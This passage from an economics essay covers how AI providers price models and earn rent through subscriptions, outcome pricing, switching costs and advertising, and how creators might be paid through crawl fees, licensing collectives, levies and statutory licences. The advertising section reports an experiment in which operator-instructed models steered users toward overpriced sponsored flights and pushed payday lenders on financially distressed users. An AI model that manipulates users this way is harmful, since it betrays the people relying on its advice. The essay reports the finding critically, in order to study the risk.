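Wide access and extractive pricing can therefore coexist, but the open model limits the extraction even if nobody switches to it. The most a provider can charge is the open model's price plus the extra value of its own model. For the law firm, that is $40, which is the open model's $10 price plus the $30 difference in value between the two models ($100 and $70).

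Price discrimination can also pay for a model that would not otherwise exist. If development costs $100 a month, a single price of $100 brings in too little to cover it, while separate prices cover it and leave $10 of rent. But nothing makes the provider stop charging separate prices once it has covered its costs.

### Why buyers keep part of the gain

Unlike the provider in the example, real providers don't know what the model is worth to each buyer. If a provider offers the same plan at $100 and at $20, the law firm will pay $20. The provider can instead put a low usage limit on the $20 plan. If the limited plan is worth $20 to the student and $30 to the law firm, the law firm could gain $10 by buying it, so the provider can charge at most $90 for the full plan.

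*The Economics of Large Language Models* (Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin, 2025) works out the most profitable set of plans for a provider with no rivals. Customers may use a model for many tasks and value each differently, but under the paper's assumptions a single number summarises how much each customer wants the model. The provider can then offer plans that combine an upfront fee with a price per token, and let each customer choose one.

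In the paper's numerical example, the keenest customer pays the highest fee but buys tokens at cost. A customer who scores half as high pays twice the cost per token. By the paper's formulas, the keenest customer keeps about two-thirds of the gain from using the model, and the customer with half the score keeps less than a quarter. More than half of potential customers get no plan, because a plan cheap enough for them would also attract people who would otherwise pay more.

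So even a monopolist may charge its best customers less than the model is worth to them, as long as it cannot tell who they are. It can charge more if it controls what they use the model for. If it sells lawyers a tool that only reads contracts and programmers a tool that only writes code, neither group has much reason to buy the other's plan, so the provider can charge each close to full value. In the numerical example, a provider that sells tokens for any purpose earns about 10 per cent less profit than one that can control the tasks.

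Many real plans fit this theory. In the Toulouse School of Economics interview *How should AI be priced?* (2026), Smolin points out that Anthropic's subscriptions, from $20 to $200 a month, give access to the same family of models but different amounts of use. OpenAI keeps its most advanced reasoning for its $200 plan. Developers, by contrast, pay the same published price per token however much they buy. Smolin takes this flat price as a sign that providers are putting growth ahead of short-term profit, in which case they could reverse that priority later. It may also reflect how easily developers can switch providers.

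A revised version of *Menu Pricing of Large Language Models* (2025) adds competition from open models. Smolin explains that customers who value AI least take the open model, while those who value it most stay with the leading provider, which cuts its mid-range prices to keep the customers in between.

### A share of what customers earn

OpenAI has said that its income should grow with the value its models create. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar (2026), wrote that licensing, intellectual property agreements and outcome-based pricing "will share in the value created". The Information reported that at Davos that month, she gave the example of OpenAI taking a licence to a drug that a customer discovers with its technology.

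After some scientists and entrepreneurs expressed alarm, OpenAI's Kevin Weil replied that this is "not something we're doing today". The Decoder's *OpenAI clarifies it won't claim ownership of user discoveries* reports him as saying that any such deal would be a special agreement with a large organisation and would not affect individual users.

A royalty on a drug could be a way of sharing risk. Suppose each research project needs $2 million worth of AI at full cost, and one project in ten produces a drug that earns $1 billion. A provider could charge $2 million per project, or take 2 per cent of the drug's earnings instead. The royalty would bring in $20 million from one project in ten, which averages $2 million per project, and a small company would pay only if it succeeded. The provider might reasonably ask for somewhat more than 2 per cent because it waits years for uncertain money. But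 a 10 per cent royalty would bring in, on average, five times the cost of the AI. A drug company would accept that only if no rival offered a comparable model for about $2 million.

A royalty would give AI providers a lasting share in a drug company's discoveries, which also rest on other people's published research. Providers resist a similar claim from writers. They can answer that the drug company agreed to the royalty in a contract, but most of the researchers whose papers trained the model made no such agreement.

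OpenAI has since tried a milder version with some of its largest customers, who can choose to pay only when its AI completes a task, such as handling a customer's complaint. The Information first reported this, and The Next Web's *OpenAI has started letting some customers pay only when the AI works* adds that the prices and terms are unknown. In *OpenAI chair says enterprise AI will shift from token costs to outcomes*, Chang (2026) reports that OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, expects companies to focus more on such pricing within a year.

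When customers pay only for results, the provider bears the risk of failure. If an attempt costs 40 cents and half of attempts succeed, each success costs the provider 80 cents, and it has to charge at least that much to cover its costs. If the success rate rises to 80 per cent, the cost per success falls to 50 cents. Customers benefit from that saving only if competition pushes the price down. If an employee would cost $6 for the same job, a provider without rivals could charge almost $6 at either success rate.

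Customer support, where outcome-based pricing is already common, looks fairly competitive. The software company Intercom charges $0.99 for each conversation its AI resolves, and its rival Zendesk charges roughly $1.20 to $1.50. Rike and Buchanan (2026) report in *Outcome Unit Gross Margin Is the Test of Outcome-Based AI Pricing* that Intercom expected each resolution to cost $1.21 and lost money at first, but later reached the margins of an ordinary software business. Part of its current margin therefore repays those early losses, and part may be rent.

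Outcome pricing also requires someone to decide what counts as success. Zendesk uses an AI model to check within 72 hours whether its product solved the problem. This can work for a complaint about a parcel, but the provider and the customer could easily disagree about whether a long research task succeeded.

### Subsidised subscriptions and meters

Subscribers pay far less for the same amount of computing than customers who pay per token. Megalaa, Kan and Patel (2026), in *Anthropic Subscriptions Offer 5x+ More Value Than OpenAI*, estimate that subscribers bring in about 10 per cent of Anthropic's revenue but can use over 40 per cent of the computing power devoted to serving customers. On those figures, other customers pay about six times as much for each unit of computing.

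If Anthropic spends 30 cents of every dollar of revenue on answering customers, subscriptions bring in 10 cents and cost 12, while other customers bring in 90 cents and cost 18. Subscriptions lose 2 cents, and the 72 cents left from other customers has to pay for developing models and everything else the company does. So the high price per token is not all rent, though it suggests that businesses have less choice than subscribers or value the models much more.

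Megalaa and colleagues regard the subsidy as a form of marketing, which providers can reduce without changing the advertised price. OpenAI halved the usage allowance in its $200 plan, which doubled the price per unit for anyone who used all of it. Providers can also change limits without announcing it. Competition makes these cuts harder to impose. OpenAI won goodwill by repeatedly resetting its users' limits, and Anthropic several times withdrew planned cuts to its own subscriptions.

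Governments have had subsidies too. OpenAI let US federal agencies use its models for $1 a year, then in September 2026 moved them to metered use at half its standard price, according to 金融界's *OpenAI结束每年1美元政府试点 转用量定价联邦雇员享五折* (2026). By then 3.5 million federal employees had used ChatGPT. The $1 price was never going to last, so its end is weak evidence of market power. The discount is better evidence, because if half price still covers OpenAI's running costs, the standard price is at least twice those costs. If it does not, OpenAI is still losing money to keep the government as a customer.

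Metering usually matches price to cost better than a flat subscription, because customers who use more computing pay more. But unlike outcome pricing, it leaves the customer with the risk of an unexpectedly large bill. Gartner's *OpenAI’s Shift to Usage-Based Pricing Drives Risk of Exploding Costs* (2026) advises companies to set token limits and depend less on a single supplier.

### Switching costs

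A provider can raise its price once customers would find it expensive to leave. Suppose a company would have to spend $60 per employee to move to an equally good rival, and it compares costs over two years. Its current provider can charge up to $2.50 more per employee per month than the rival before the company would save money by moving.

*Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) argues that as tokens get cheaper, rents move to the things around the model, such as an agent's stored memory and the format in which it calls other software. Each provider has its own format, so customers who switch have to adapt their programs. Friar describes the next phase of OpenAI's business as agents that run continuously and "carry context over time", which she expects to make usage deeper and more predictable. An assistant that remembers two years of a team's decisions is harder to replace because it is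 more useful than a new one.

Providers can compete for customers before locking them in. A provider that expects to collect an extra $60 later can afford to discount up to $60 now, so a new customer may pay no more overall. Today's cheap subscriptions may partly be such discounts. The discount does little to help a customer who did not foresee the switching cost, or whose use grows tenfold after the discount ends.

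AI also lowers some switching costs, because a coding agent can rewrite a program to work with another provider's model. Customers who keep their records in a format they control can take them to the new provider. Memory stored on the old provider's servers is harder to move, unless that provider offers a usable export or the law requires one.

### A lasting lead at the frontier

High prices could also last if one provider stayed well ahead. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) finds that prices halved about every 1.1 years for the cheapest models and every 1.55 years for mid-range models, but followed no such pattern for the best models. The best reasoning models cost on average 31.5 times as much as ordinary ones. The paper describes this premium as a rent on innovation that new competitors keep in check, though some of it presumably covers the cost of additional computing.

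*State of AI* (2026), a study of usage on OpenRouter, found little relation between a model's price and how much people used it. Closed models handled the expensive work, and open models handled the cheap, high-volume work. The study concludes that providers of closed models can still charge high prices for critical tasks.

Even if rivals catch up within months, as people usually reply, a provider could keep its prices high for years if it were always the first to build the next, better model. In the earlier example, if the open model improves until it is worth $95 to the law firm instead of $70, the most the provider can charge falls from $40 to $15. But the provider will also have improved its own model, and if the new one is worth $150, it can charge $65. It would need part of that income to pay for developing new models.

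A small lead in model quality can also be very valuable to customers who compete with one another. Two law firms fighting the same case may each pay a lot for a model slightly better than the other's, even when the free alternative is excellent. A student writing an essay has no such reason to pay more. Extractive prices therefore seem more likely to last in trading, litigation and security than in everyday use.

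A provider might also withhold its best model from general sale and use it to develop drugs or software itself. If a model could find a drug worth $100 million, selling access to the model for $1 million would look like a bad deal. OpenAI's $200 plan is a mild form of withholding, since anyone can still buy it. Keeping a model entirely in-house would be a more serious threat, because low public prices would then apply only to second-best models.

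But to sell a drug it discovered, the provider would also need laboratories, clinical trials and regulatory approval. Drug companies already have these, so the provider may earn more by working with them. Keeping the model to itself would also mean giving up sales of access while still paying for development, and a rival could release an equally good model. These objections are weaker for software, which an AI provider can write and sell without much help. Outsiders may also find it hard to tell whether a company is holding back a model for profit or because it considers the model dangerous.

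### Exclusive content licences

Providers might keep out competitors by buying up the content that a new model needs. The economist Christian Peukert, writing for ProMarket, argues that one exclusive contract lasting several years could keep decades of news or scientific papers from competitors. Even without an exclusive contract, the largest buyers may get lower prices or earlier access. He expects a few big AI companies to buy from a few big publishers, which would mean higher prices for users and lower fees for everyone else's content.

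Licence fees favour large companies even when every company pays the same amount. A licence that costs $50 million a year works out at 50 cents per subscriber for a company with 100 million subscribers, and $50 per subscriber for a company with one million.

Peukert also stresses that content goes out of date, so a newcomer cannot rely on an old archive. In a field experiment on personalised news recommendations, he and his colleagues found that the benefit of knowing what a reader had clicked on disappeared after a day and a half without fresh data. He acknowledges that this is an extreme case. What a model learns about chemistry or grammar stays useful for much longer.

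The known deals give some reassurance, because sellers often have more than one buyer. News Corp, for example, has contracts with both OpenAI and Meta. Selling to several companies usually pays better, since another copy of an archive costs almost nothing to make. If four providers would each pay $10 million, a buyer that wants exclusive rights has to offer more than $40 million. That is worthwhile only if shutting out its three rivals is worth more than the extra $30 million, which is unlikely when other newspapers report much the same events. An exclusive deal is more plausible for a collection without a good substitute, such as a country's main legal database.

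Newcomers can also start from an open-weight model that someone else has trained on a large body of text, so exclusive licences are more likely to restrict their access to current news and specialist material than to stop them from offering a capable model. Peukert proposes to prevent the problem with a statutory licence open to every developer.

### Advertising and attention rents

AI providers can earn rent even from people who pay nothing, by selling their attention to advertisers. In February 2026, OpenAI began showing advertisements below ChatGPT's answers to users of its free plan and its cheapest paid plan, Go. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* says that advertising pays for infrastructure and that users can avoid the advertisements by buying a more expensive plan or accepting fewer free messages. Google shows advertisements around and sometimes inside its AI Overviews, while Anthropic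 has promised to keep them out of Claude, according to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026).

After Cyber Monday, OpenAI's advertising revenue was running at $3 billion a year, up from $2 billion before the holiday season, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, so the ads bring in less than 25 cents per user a month. That looks more like a contribution to costs than a large rent. Some advertising agencies have also complained of poor results, according to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026), and advertisers who can spend their money elsewhere will not overpay for long.

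O'Reilly, Strauss and Mazzucato argue in *Algorithmic attention rents* that platforms become better able to extract rent as they grow, because their algorithms decide what users see. For example, a new shopping site has to put the best products first to keep shoppers coming back. Once shoppers rely on it, the site can sell the top places. Sellers then pay for attention that good products used to get free, and shoppers may face higher prices or worse choices.

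Amazon is their main example. In *Amazon's Algorithmic Rents*, Strauss, O'Reilly and Mazzucato (2024) argue that shoppers use the site's ranking to judge what is good, so they may never notice a better product further down. They are replying to Amazon's defenders, who say that a shopper who sees poor results can go to another site with one click. Typically, four of Amazon's top five results are advertisements. Rock, Strauss and colleagues (2023), in *Behind the Clicks*, found that people click on prominently placed products even when they are more expensive or worse rated. Among the most-clicked products, advertised ones cost 17 per cent more than ordinary ones and were a third less relevant to the search.

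However, shoppers often distrust listings labelled "sponsored" and prefer to click on ordinary results near the top, according to research reported by Danelski (2023). Advertising can also help shoppers find good new products that don't yet rank highly.

Yu (2024), in *The Welfare Effects of Sponsored Product Advertising*, used data from over a million Amazon searches to estimate how shoppers, sellers and Amazon would respond if ordinary results replaced all the advertisements. If Amazon kept its commission on sales the same, shoppers would be 12.6 per cent better off and sellers' profits would rise by 14.1 per cent. But Amazon would have reason to raise its commission by 4.7 percentage points, which would leave shoppers 4.3 per cent worse off than they are now and cut sellers' profits by 8.4 per cent. Banning one way of collecting rent may therefore lead a platform to collect it in another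 way. Yu finds that limiting the number of advertisements would work better than banning them.

A similar trade-off applies to ChatGPT, since without advertising OpenAI might reduce free use or charge for it. But the danger to users could be greater, because someone who asks a chatbot for advice may see one recommendation instead of a page of 60 products. OpenAI's system also interprets a person's intentions over several turns of conversation before it auctions the ad space, according to *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026).

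Models will follow a sponsor's interests if their operator tells them to. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeats an earlier experiment in which a model acts as a travel assistant for a site with sponsors. A user asks for a flight, and the model can recommend a sponsored one at $1,200 to $1,500 or a similar one at $500 to $700. Ten open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight in 47 per cent of trials on average, and two older OpenAI models did so in 53 per cent. When told to promote payday lenders, both OpenAI models recommended them to users in financial trouble every time.

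Asking first for a neutral comparison table cut recommendations of the expensive flight to 1 per cent for the open-weight models and to zero for OpenAI's. So users can protect themselves fairly easily if they suspect they need to.

The experiment shows what models can do, but it is not evidence that ChatGPT does it. OpenAI says that advertisements do not influence its answers, and it displays them separately. But NYU Stern's *OpenAI’s New Business Model* points out that users cannot check whether a provider has adjusted a model to favour certain products. The temptation to do so may be greater when advertisers pay by the click, because a slightly warmer description of a product that triples the clicks also triples the revenue. OpenAI planned in April to charge this way for some advertisements, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Plans New Pricing for ChatGPT Ads* (2026).

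Strauss and colleagues say Amazon moved from putting growth above all else to a "quest for profit". OpenAI may be starting a similar shift. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants Workers Focused on Revenue Growth Ahead of IPO* (2026) reports that the company now wants employees to focus on short-term revenue instead of gaining users. But ChatGPT's advertising business is still less than a tenth the size of the $37.7 billion Amazon business that Strauss and colleagues studied, and ChatGPT users can switch to a chatbot without ads.

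Attention rents also affect the people whose work the answers draw on. Suppose a magazine tests 30 vacuum cleaners and a chatbot uses the results to recommend one. A manufacturer pays to advertise below the answer, and the provider keeps the money, though the magazine might once have sold that advertisement itself.

O'Reilly and colleagues propose that regulators make platforms disclose the measures they use to direct users' attention. For a chatbot, these could include how often it recommends advertisers' products compared with similar ones from non-advertisers.

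## Which payment arrangements could return value to creators?

A magazine whose vacuum cleaner tests are used in a chatbot's answers could charge the chatbot's provider for each page its crawler reads, or for each answer that relies on the tests. It could also sell one licence together with thousands of other publishers. A government could instead set the fee, or collect a levy and spend the money on new work.

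These arrangements can be compared by what the AI provider pays for, who measures it, who receives the money, whether a new AI firm could afford to take part, and whether the payments lead anyone to produce new work. Some are operating, mostly as small tests, and the rest are proposals.

### Paying for each page

In July 2025, Cloudflare began testing a way for websites to charge crawlers for each page. Cloudflare's *Introducing pay per crawl* explains that a site can respond to a crawler with its price and code 402, a little-used web signal that means "Payment Required". If the crawler accepts the price, it gets the page, and Cloudflare bills the crawler's owner and pays the site.

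Cloudflare sees every request, so the site and the AI company do not have to trust each other's counts. But the AI company pays before it knows whether a page is useful. If only 15 per cent of the pages a chatbot fetches appear in its answers, a company that values a useful page at 2 cents should pay no more than 0.3 cents for each page it fetches.

Stack Overflow is the best-known site that charges AI crawlers while letting people read for free, according to Godberry Studios (2026). The fee goes to the company, so the programmers who wrote the answers benefit only if the company shares the money or spends it on the site.

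Cloudflare is now extending the idea with a system that lets sites charge for datasets and software services as well as pages, according to *Announcing the Monetization Gateway* (Lohe, 2026). Customers pay in stablecoins, digital tokens tied to a currency such as the dollar. The system was in a closed test by October, according to *Cloudflare Moves Monetization Gateway & Pay Per Use Into Beta* (Southern, 2026). *Cloudflare CEO Likens AI Agent Optimization To A New Version Of SEO* (Southern, 2026) reports the chief executive's statement that OpenAI pays for hints about which pages have changed. If one page in 100 changes each day, a crawler with these hints can skip the other 99.

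A price per page suits a new AI firm that retrieves a few pages for each question, because the firm pays little while it has few customers. The same price is a much greater burden on a firm that wants to train a model from scratch. A billion pages at 1 cent each would cost $10 million, and established providers copied many of the same pages for free.

### Would tolls enclose the web?

Search engines, archives and researchers all depend on software that reads pages without paying each owner. If every site charged for this, much of the web would in effect stop being open. At 1 cent a page, a student who wanted to study 10 million news pages would need $100,000, which Google could easily afford. Ordinary readers might pay too, since someone who asks an AI assistant to compare 30 insurance policies is also reading through software.

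Tolls on AI bots could make the web worse even for people who never use AI. Some bots pretend to be human visitors, so a site that wants to charge them may end up making everybody log in. Tolls would also give a few companies a lot of control. In July 2026 Cloudflare announced that from 15 September it would by default block AI training bots from pages with advertisements (Constantin, 2026, *Cloudflare gives AI crawlers a September deadline to pay up*). Many site owners never change a default, so one company's choice can close many pages to these bots.

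Khattar and Kostakis reply that AI firms are more than "readers at scale", because they turn a public resource into a core part of a profitable business. They think fairness requires at least a charge for this. Free reading by machines may not last anyway, because a site that loses its visitors and has no other income may put up a paywall for everyone or close.

This reply works best for Wikipedia and other openly licensed sites, whose text anyone may copy and give away. A newspaper's free articles don't come with that permission, so a toll on them can keep researchers and small firms out. Sites could exempt these groups, and Southern reports that sites may charge AI agents less if the agents state why they are visiting. But a company could claim that its commercial crawler was doing research, so somebody would have to check such claims.

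### Paying for what ends up in an answer

Cloudflare's newer scheme, *Pay Per Use* (2026), charges AI companies for the publisher content they use, rather than for each page they read. The companies report their use, and Cloudflare bills them and pays the publisher. The scheme entered testing on 30 September.

A publisher has to rely on the AI company to count how often its articles are used. It can see that a bot fetched an article once, but not how many answers drew on the stored copy. If the company used the article in 1,000 answers and reported 600, the publisher could not tell. A contract could let an independent auditor compare a sample of answers with the company's reports, though a small publisher could hardly afford to hire one alone.

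Under Google's licensing program, Google decides both whether a publisher's content contributed to an answer and what that contribution is worth. Davies and Guaglione (2026), in *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers*, report that Google pays when content contributes "significantly" to an answer in Gemini, AI Overviews or AI Mode, a chatbot-like version of Google's search. Publishers see a monthly figure in Search Console, Google's tool for website owners, but not how Google calculated it.

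According to the help page described in *Google Paying About 100 Publishers 0.1% Of Ad Revenue* (Schwartz, 2026), a page counts if it influences what the AI writes. It doesn't count if Google's system uses it only after writing the answer, to confirm a fact or add a link. A newspaper may therefore earn nothing when its reporting is used to confirm an answer.

Schwartz quotes The Information's figures for what the roughly 100 participants have earned:

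- One early participant earns more than $1 million a year.
- Another has earned $50,000 to $60,000 in a few months.
- Some smaller sites have earned less than $1,000 over several months.
- For several small and midsize sites, the payments come to less than 0.1 per cent of advertising revenue.

Suppose a site earns $1 million a year from advertising and gets half its visitors from Google. If it loses a tenth of its Google visitors, and its advertising revenue falls in proportion to its total visitors, it loses $50,000 a year. A payment of 0.1 per cent of the original $1 million would return $1,000.

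The payments also change from month to month for no reason that publishers can see, so an editor can't rely on them to hire a reporter. *Google tests AI payments to publishers, but payouts vary widely* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that subjects with keen readers and little competing coverage, such as anime and gaming, tend to earn more. We would expect this if Google pays for what it can't easily replace. Such a rule could be a good incentive, since it rewards people for writing what nobody else has written, but only if publishers know the rule.

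One executive in the pilot thinks Google is testing a deal in which it uses publishers' work and decides what the work is worth. Abu-Fadel reports that publishers have had little power to object, but that Britain's competition regulator has now required Google to let them leave its AI answers without losing their place in ordinary search. The European Commission is investigating the same issue. In *Google’s ongoing commitment to supporting the information ecosystem*, Erickson says Google has introduced new controls for site owners. Opting out will help a publisher with unusual content but will do little for one of 50 sites with much the same lasagne recipe.

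Under a separate programme, Google pays more than 200 news publications for broader rights and special delivery. Its payments for contributions to answers cover only retrieval, so publishers get nothing from them for Gemini's training on their archives.

### Faking a contribution

When payment depends on use, people have a reason to fake use. In 2024, US prosecutors charged a man with collecting more than $10 million in music royalties by having bots play AI-generated songs.

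Text is even cheaper to produce. At the price OpenAI set for its Luna model in July, 100,000 pages of 1,000 words would cost about $160 to write. If one page in 100 earned 20 cents, the owner would receive $200. Under pay per crawl, the pages would not need to be good, because the crawler pays before it reads them.

If payments come from a fixed fund, anyone who inflates their use count takes money from honest publishers. Suppose a fund of $1 million pays for a million uses, or $1 each. A cheat then adds 250,000 uses, either by flooding the web with pages or by asking a chatbot questions that lead to their own site. Each use is now worth 80 cents, and the cheat collects $200,000 that would have gone to the others. The worst case for the magazine is that another site has AI rewrite the magazine's vacuum cleaner tests and gets paid in its place.

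Payers can check who runs a site, hold back payments for a few months, or give more weight to whoever published a fact first. All of these measures cost money. Strict checks also favour well-known publishers over unknown writers with something new to report, the people an open payment scheme was supposed to help.

### The licence Yahoo joined

The Internet Licensing Collective is a non-profit that sells AI companies a single licence to its members' content. It launched on 12 November 2026 with more than 3,000 media brands, content owners and platforms, according to *The Internet Licensing Collective Pays Publisher For AI Usage* (Schwartz, 2026). Its first customer is Yahoo, which needs the content for Scout, its AI search engine.

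Yahoo pays one fee for everything in the collective. The amount is secret, but *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model* (Guaglione, 2026) reports that it depends on revenue. At a rate of 5 per cent, a startup with revenue of $1 million would pay $50,000 and a company with $1 billion would pay $50 million for the same content. The collective's co-founder Doug Leeds says the percentage also rises as revenue grows. This suits new firms much better than a fixed fee or a separate contract with each publisher.

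The collective divides the money according to how much of a publisher's content an answer uses and whether the answer credits the publisher. Deck (2026), quoting Guaglione's article, gives the example of an AI product that uses one publisher's page to check a fact and displays detailed election results from the Associated Press (AP), with credit. The first publisher might get a smaller share than the AP, and in Google's pilot it might get nothing. Leeds contrasts the collective with "black-box" schemes, and published rules are an improvement on Google's unexplained monthly figure. But clear rules don't prove that the usage counts are right, and much of the use takes place inside Yahoo's own product.

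Yahoo's decision is weak evidence of whether the largest AI providers will sign, because Yahoo is itself a publisher and Digiday listed it among the members when the collective first launched in 2025 under the name RSL. The deal also doesn't settle payment for training. Scout runs mainly on Anthropic's Claude, according to Axios' *Yahoo launches AI answer engine, Scout* (2026), but Yahoo holds the licence, for use in Scout. A publisher can therefore earn money when Scout retrieves its article without being paid by the company that made the model.

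Expectations for collective licensing are very high. *RSL's AI-use compensation plan for news* (Veseling, 2026) reports that John Boyden, the collective's head of partnerships, spoke in April of a "$100 billion opportunity". That is twice OpenAI's yearly revenue. Guaglione cites an estimate by Mather Economics, which analyses data for publishers, that collective licensing could bring in 15 to 35 per cent of AI companies' revenue. That estimate comes from an economic model, not from actual prices paid.

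The $20 subscription from earlier costs $17 to provide, including development, so a fee of 15 per cent would take $3, all of the provider's rent. At 35 per cent, the provider would have to charge about $26 to cover its costs, so users would pay a large part of the fee. A provider that already sells below cost would have to raise its price further or lose more money.

Boyden says that for the vast majority of publishers, payment is "effectively zero" today, so they lose little by joining. Membership is free, and the collective will keep a percentage of the fees to cover its costs, as the American songwriters' society ASCAP does. If it kept 10 per cent, a publisher would get 90 cents of each dollar. An author with a 20 per cent royalty would get 18 cents, and a staff journalist might get nothing. The AI start-up ProRata offers publishers half of its revenue, according to Digiday, but that would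 still be little money if its revenue is small.

Members may also leave at any time and sell to AI companies on their own. This makes them easy to recruit but weakens the collective, because an AI provider that wants only the ten best members can buy from them directly and ignore the licence.

### Bargaining as a group

Vincent, Prewitt and Li want the people who produce information, including journalists, researchers and artists, to bargain collectively with AI companies. Trusted organisations would represent them, somewhat as unions do, and control access to their data. The collective that Yahoo joined mostly represents website owners. A coalition of writers could insist on a fixed share for the author, or ask for something other than money, such as credit or cheap access to the finished model.

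A coalition's power would come from being able to refuse. In the earlier example of the AI firm and three archives, the archives doubled their share by acting together. But refusing works only for material the provider doesn't already have, so a coalition would have more bargaining power over next year's articles than over old ones. Payment for future articles is also the most likely to lead to new work.

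Many writers are freelancers, who would need an exemption from competition law to bargain together over price. Employees may bargain collectively, but independent sellers who agree on a price usually break that law. If a coalition of writers got an exemption and sold to every AI firm on similar terms, newcomers could still enter the market, but selling only to the highest bidder could help that firm shut out the rest.

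Governments can also force buyers to negotiate. Brookings points to Australia and Canada, which passed laws to make large platforms bargain with news publishers. In 2023, Google agreed to pay C$100 million a year in Canada, while Meta blocked news on Facebook and Instagram there instead of paying. An AI provider could similarly leave a country's news out of its answers, but it would have more to lose than Meta because people ask chatbots about current events and can switch to one that covers them.

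### Statutory licences

Under a statutory licence, the law gives every AI developer permission to use the works and a public body sets the fee, so nobody has to negotiate. Peukert favours this because no developer could then buy exclusive rights and shut out newcomers. According to Brookings, a study for the European Parliament also recommends a statutory licence and warns that voluntary deals cover only some kinds of content, which leaves models with incomplete and biased data.

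Creators would lose the right to refuse, so a novelist who doesn't want a machine to learn from her books at any price would have to accept the fee. Brookings prefers a version in which publishers may opt out and make their own deals. The publishers with the most valuable content might then leave, and developers would pay for a licence to the rest. A committee of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the British parliament, instead recommended ruling out any exception for training on copyrighted works and relying on licences that owners agree to.

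The public body would know less than the companies about the value of the works, and no data attribution method can yet measure it. Each percentage point of $50 billion in revenue is worth $500 million a year. Tullock would have expected both sides to spend a good part of that on lobbying.

The governments that have considered such payments are at different stages:

- The EU's 2019 copyright directive lets developers copy works for data analysis unless the owner has opted out, with no fee set by law. In a resolution of 10 March 2026 the European Parliament accused AI providers of widespread copyright violations, but a resolution does not change the law.
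- In India, a government committee proposed a compulsory training licence in December 2025. Owners could not refuse, and developers would pay a share of their revenue to a single non-profit body, which would distribute it.
- In Brazil, the Senate passed a bill in December 2024 that would give rights holders a claim to payment for training. The bill then went to the lower house.

Even a well-set fee may not reach creators. The legal scholar Elena Izyumenko argues that "AI remuneration may be defended in the name of creators' human rights" while creators get little or nothing. Rijo (2026), in *AI licensing fees may bypass creators, University of Amsterdam paper argues*, explains that Izyumenko distinguishes human rights law, which protects authors' interests in their own work, from copyright, which often belongs to a publisher, record label or film studio.

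Izyumenko considers giving creators a residual right, which would entitle them to payment even after they sell the copyright. A law that also stopped authors from signing this right away would partly answer Doctorow's complaint that publishers take whatever new rights authors receive. But a publisher that expects an author to collect $200 from AI companies might offer an advance of $4,800 instead of $5,000 for the next book. For a book already under contract, the author would keep the whole $200.

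### Publicly funded models

A government could skip licence fees and fund a model that everyone may use. Switzerland has done this on a modest scale. In September 2025 two of its universities and its national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open-weight model trained on public data that excluded sites whose owners had opted out of AI crawling.

The public gets its return as access to the model, so nobody has to measure individual contributions. New AI firms also benefit because they can build on the model without paying to develop their own. Access would still not be free, because running the model costs $12 of the $20 in the subscription example, and taxpayers would bear the cost of development.

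A public model gives a novelist who has lost sales the same benefit as everyone else. It leads to new work only if the budget also pays for some, such as textbooks or recordings in languages with little text online. It would also need new money every year or two to keep up with commercial models.

### Levies and data rent

Khattar and Kostakis propose a "commons levy" on companies that use shared resources such as Wikipedia on a large scale. The money would go to the institutions that maintain these resources. They would combine the levy with public funds and long-term grants. If the levy were compulsory, unlike Wikimedia's charge for fast delivery, no company could leave its rivals to pay.

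A levy's design depends on what counts as heavy use. A levy on traffic would charge a great deal to a company that crawls carelessly and almost nothing to a company that downloads Wikipedia once, even if it uses the text in a billion answers. A levy on revenue avoids this problem and could exempt small firms so they can still enter the market.

A related idea, data rent, is modelled on ground rent, the yearly payment a building's owner makes to the owner of the land under it. An AI provider would own its model but keep paying for the knowledge it was built on as long as the model earned money. Nobody would have to guess the value of the text in advance, as the buyer of a one-off licence must.

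Ricardo's theory gives a reason to favour this charge. The best land exists whatever its owner earns, so taking the rent does not reduce the amount of land. Text that people have already written is similar. But the charge would fall on the AI provider, which has to recover the money it spent developing its model. A 20 per cent charge on a $20 subscription would take $4, which is the $3 of rent plus $1 of the money that repays development. The charge would also have to fund upkeep, because knowledge, unlike land, goes out of date. A public fund would probably have to act as the landlord, because the knowledge commons has millions of contributors and no registered owner.

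Small charges do less harm. If competition had already brought the price down to $17, a levy of 1 per cent of revenue would add about 17 cents.

| Arrangement | Status | What the AI company pays for | Who measures it | Who gets the money | Effect on new AI firms | Support for new work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay per crawl | In testing since 2025 | Each page it reads | Cloudflare | Site owners | Cheap for retrieval, expensive for training | Depends on what sites do with the fee |
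| Google's pilot | In testing, about 100 publishers | Significant contributions to answers | Google | Site owners | None directly, since only Google pays | Weak for small sites so far |
| Internet Licensing Collective | Launched in November 2026, one customer | Use in answers | Probably the customer | Member publishers | Good, because the fee follows revenue | No results yet |
| Collective bargaining | Proposal; Australia and Canada have similar laws for news | Whatever the two sides agree | Whoever they agree on | Members of the coalition | Depends on whether all firms get similar terms | Strongest for future work |
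| Statutory licence | Proposals | Use of any work the law covers | A public body | Rights holders, and creators if the law reserves them a share | Good, if the fee follows revenue | Depends on the creators' share |
| Publicly funded model | Operating in Switzerland | Nothing; taxpayers fund the model | Nobody needs to | No direct payment to creators | Good, because they can build on it | Only if the budget pays for it |
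| Commons levy | Proposal | Heavy use of shared resources | Depends on the law | Institutions such as Wikimedia | Good, if small firms are exempt | Pays for upkeep and new contributions |
| Data rent | Proposal | Continuing use of past work | Tax authorities, if based on revenue | Probably a public fund | Good, if the rate is low | Depends on how the fund spends it |

### Ten million people or a few institutions?

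If a fund for creators received 1 per cent of OpenAI's yearly revenue, which is roughly $50 billion, it would have $500 million. Shared equally among 10 million creators, that comes to $50 each, or two and a half months of a $20 monthly subscription. If finding and paying each person cost $10, administration would use up a fifth of the fund.

Paying creators according to how much their work is used would give a few people more than an equal split would, and most people less. If the most-used 1 per cent of creators got half the money, those 100,000 people would receive $2,500 each and the other 9.9 million about $25 each.

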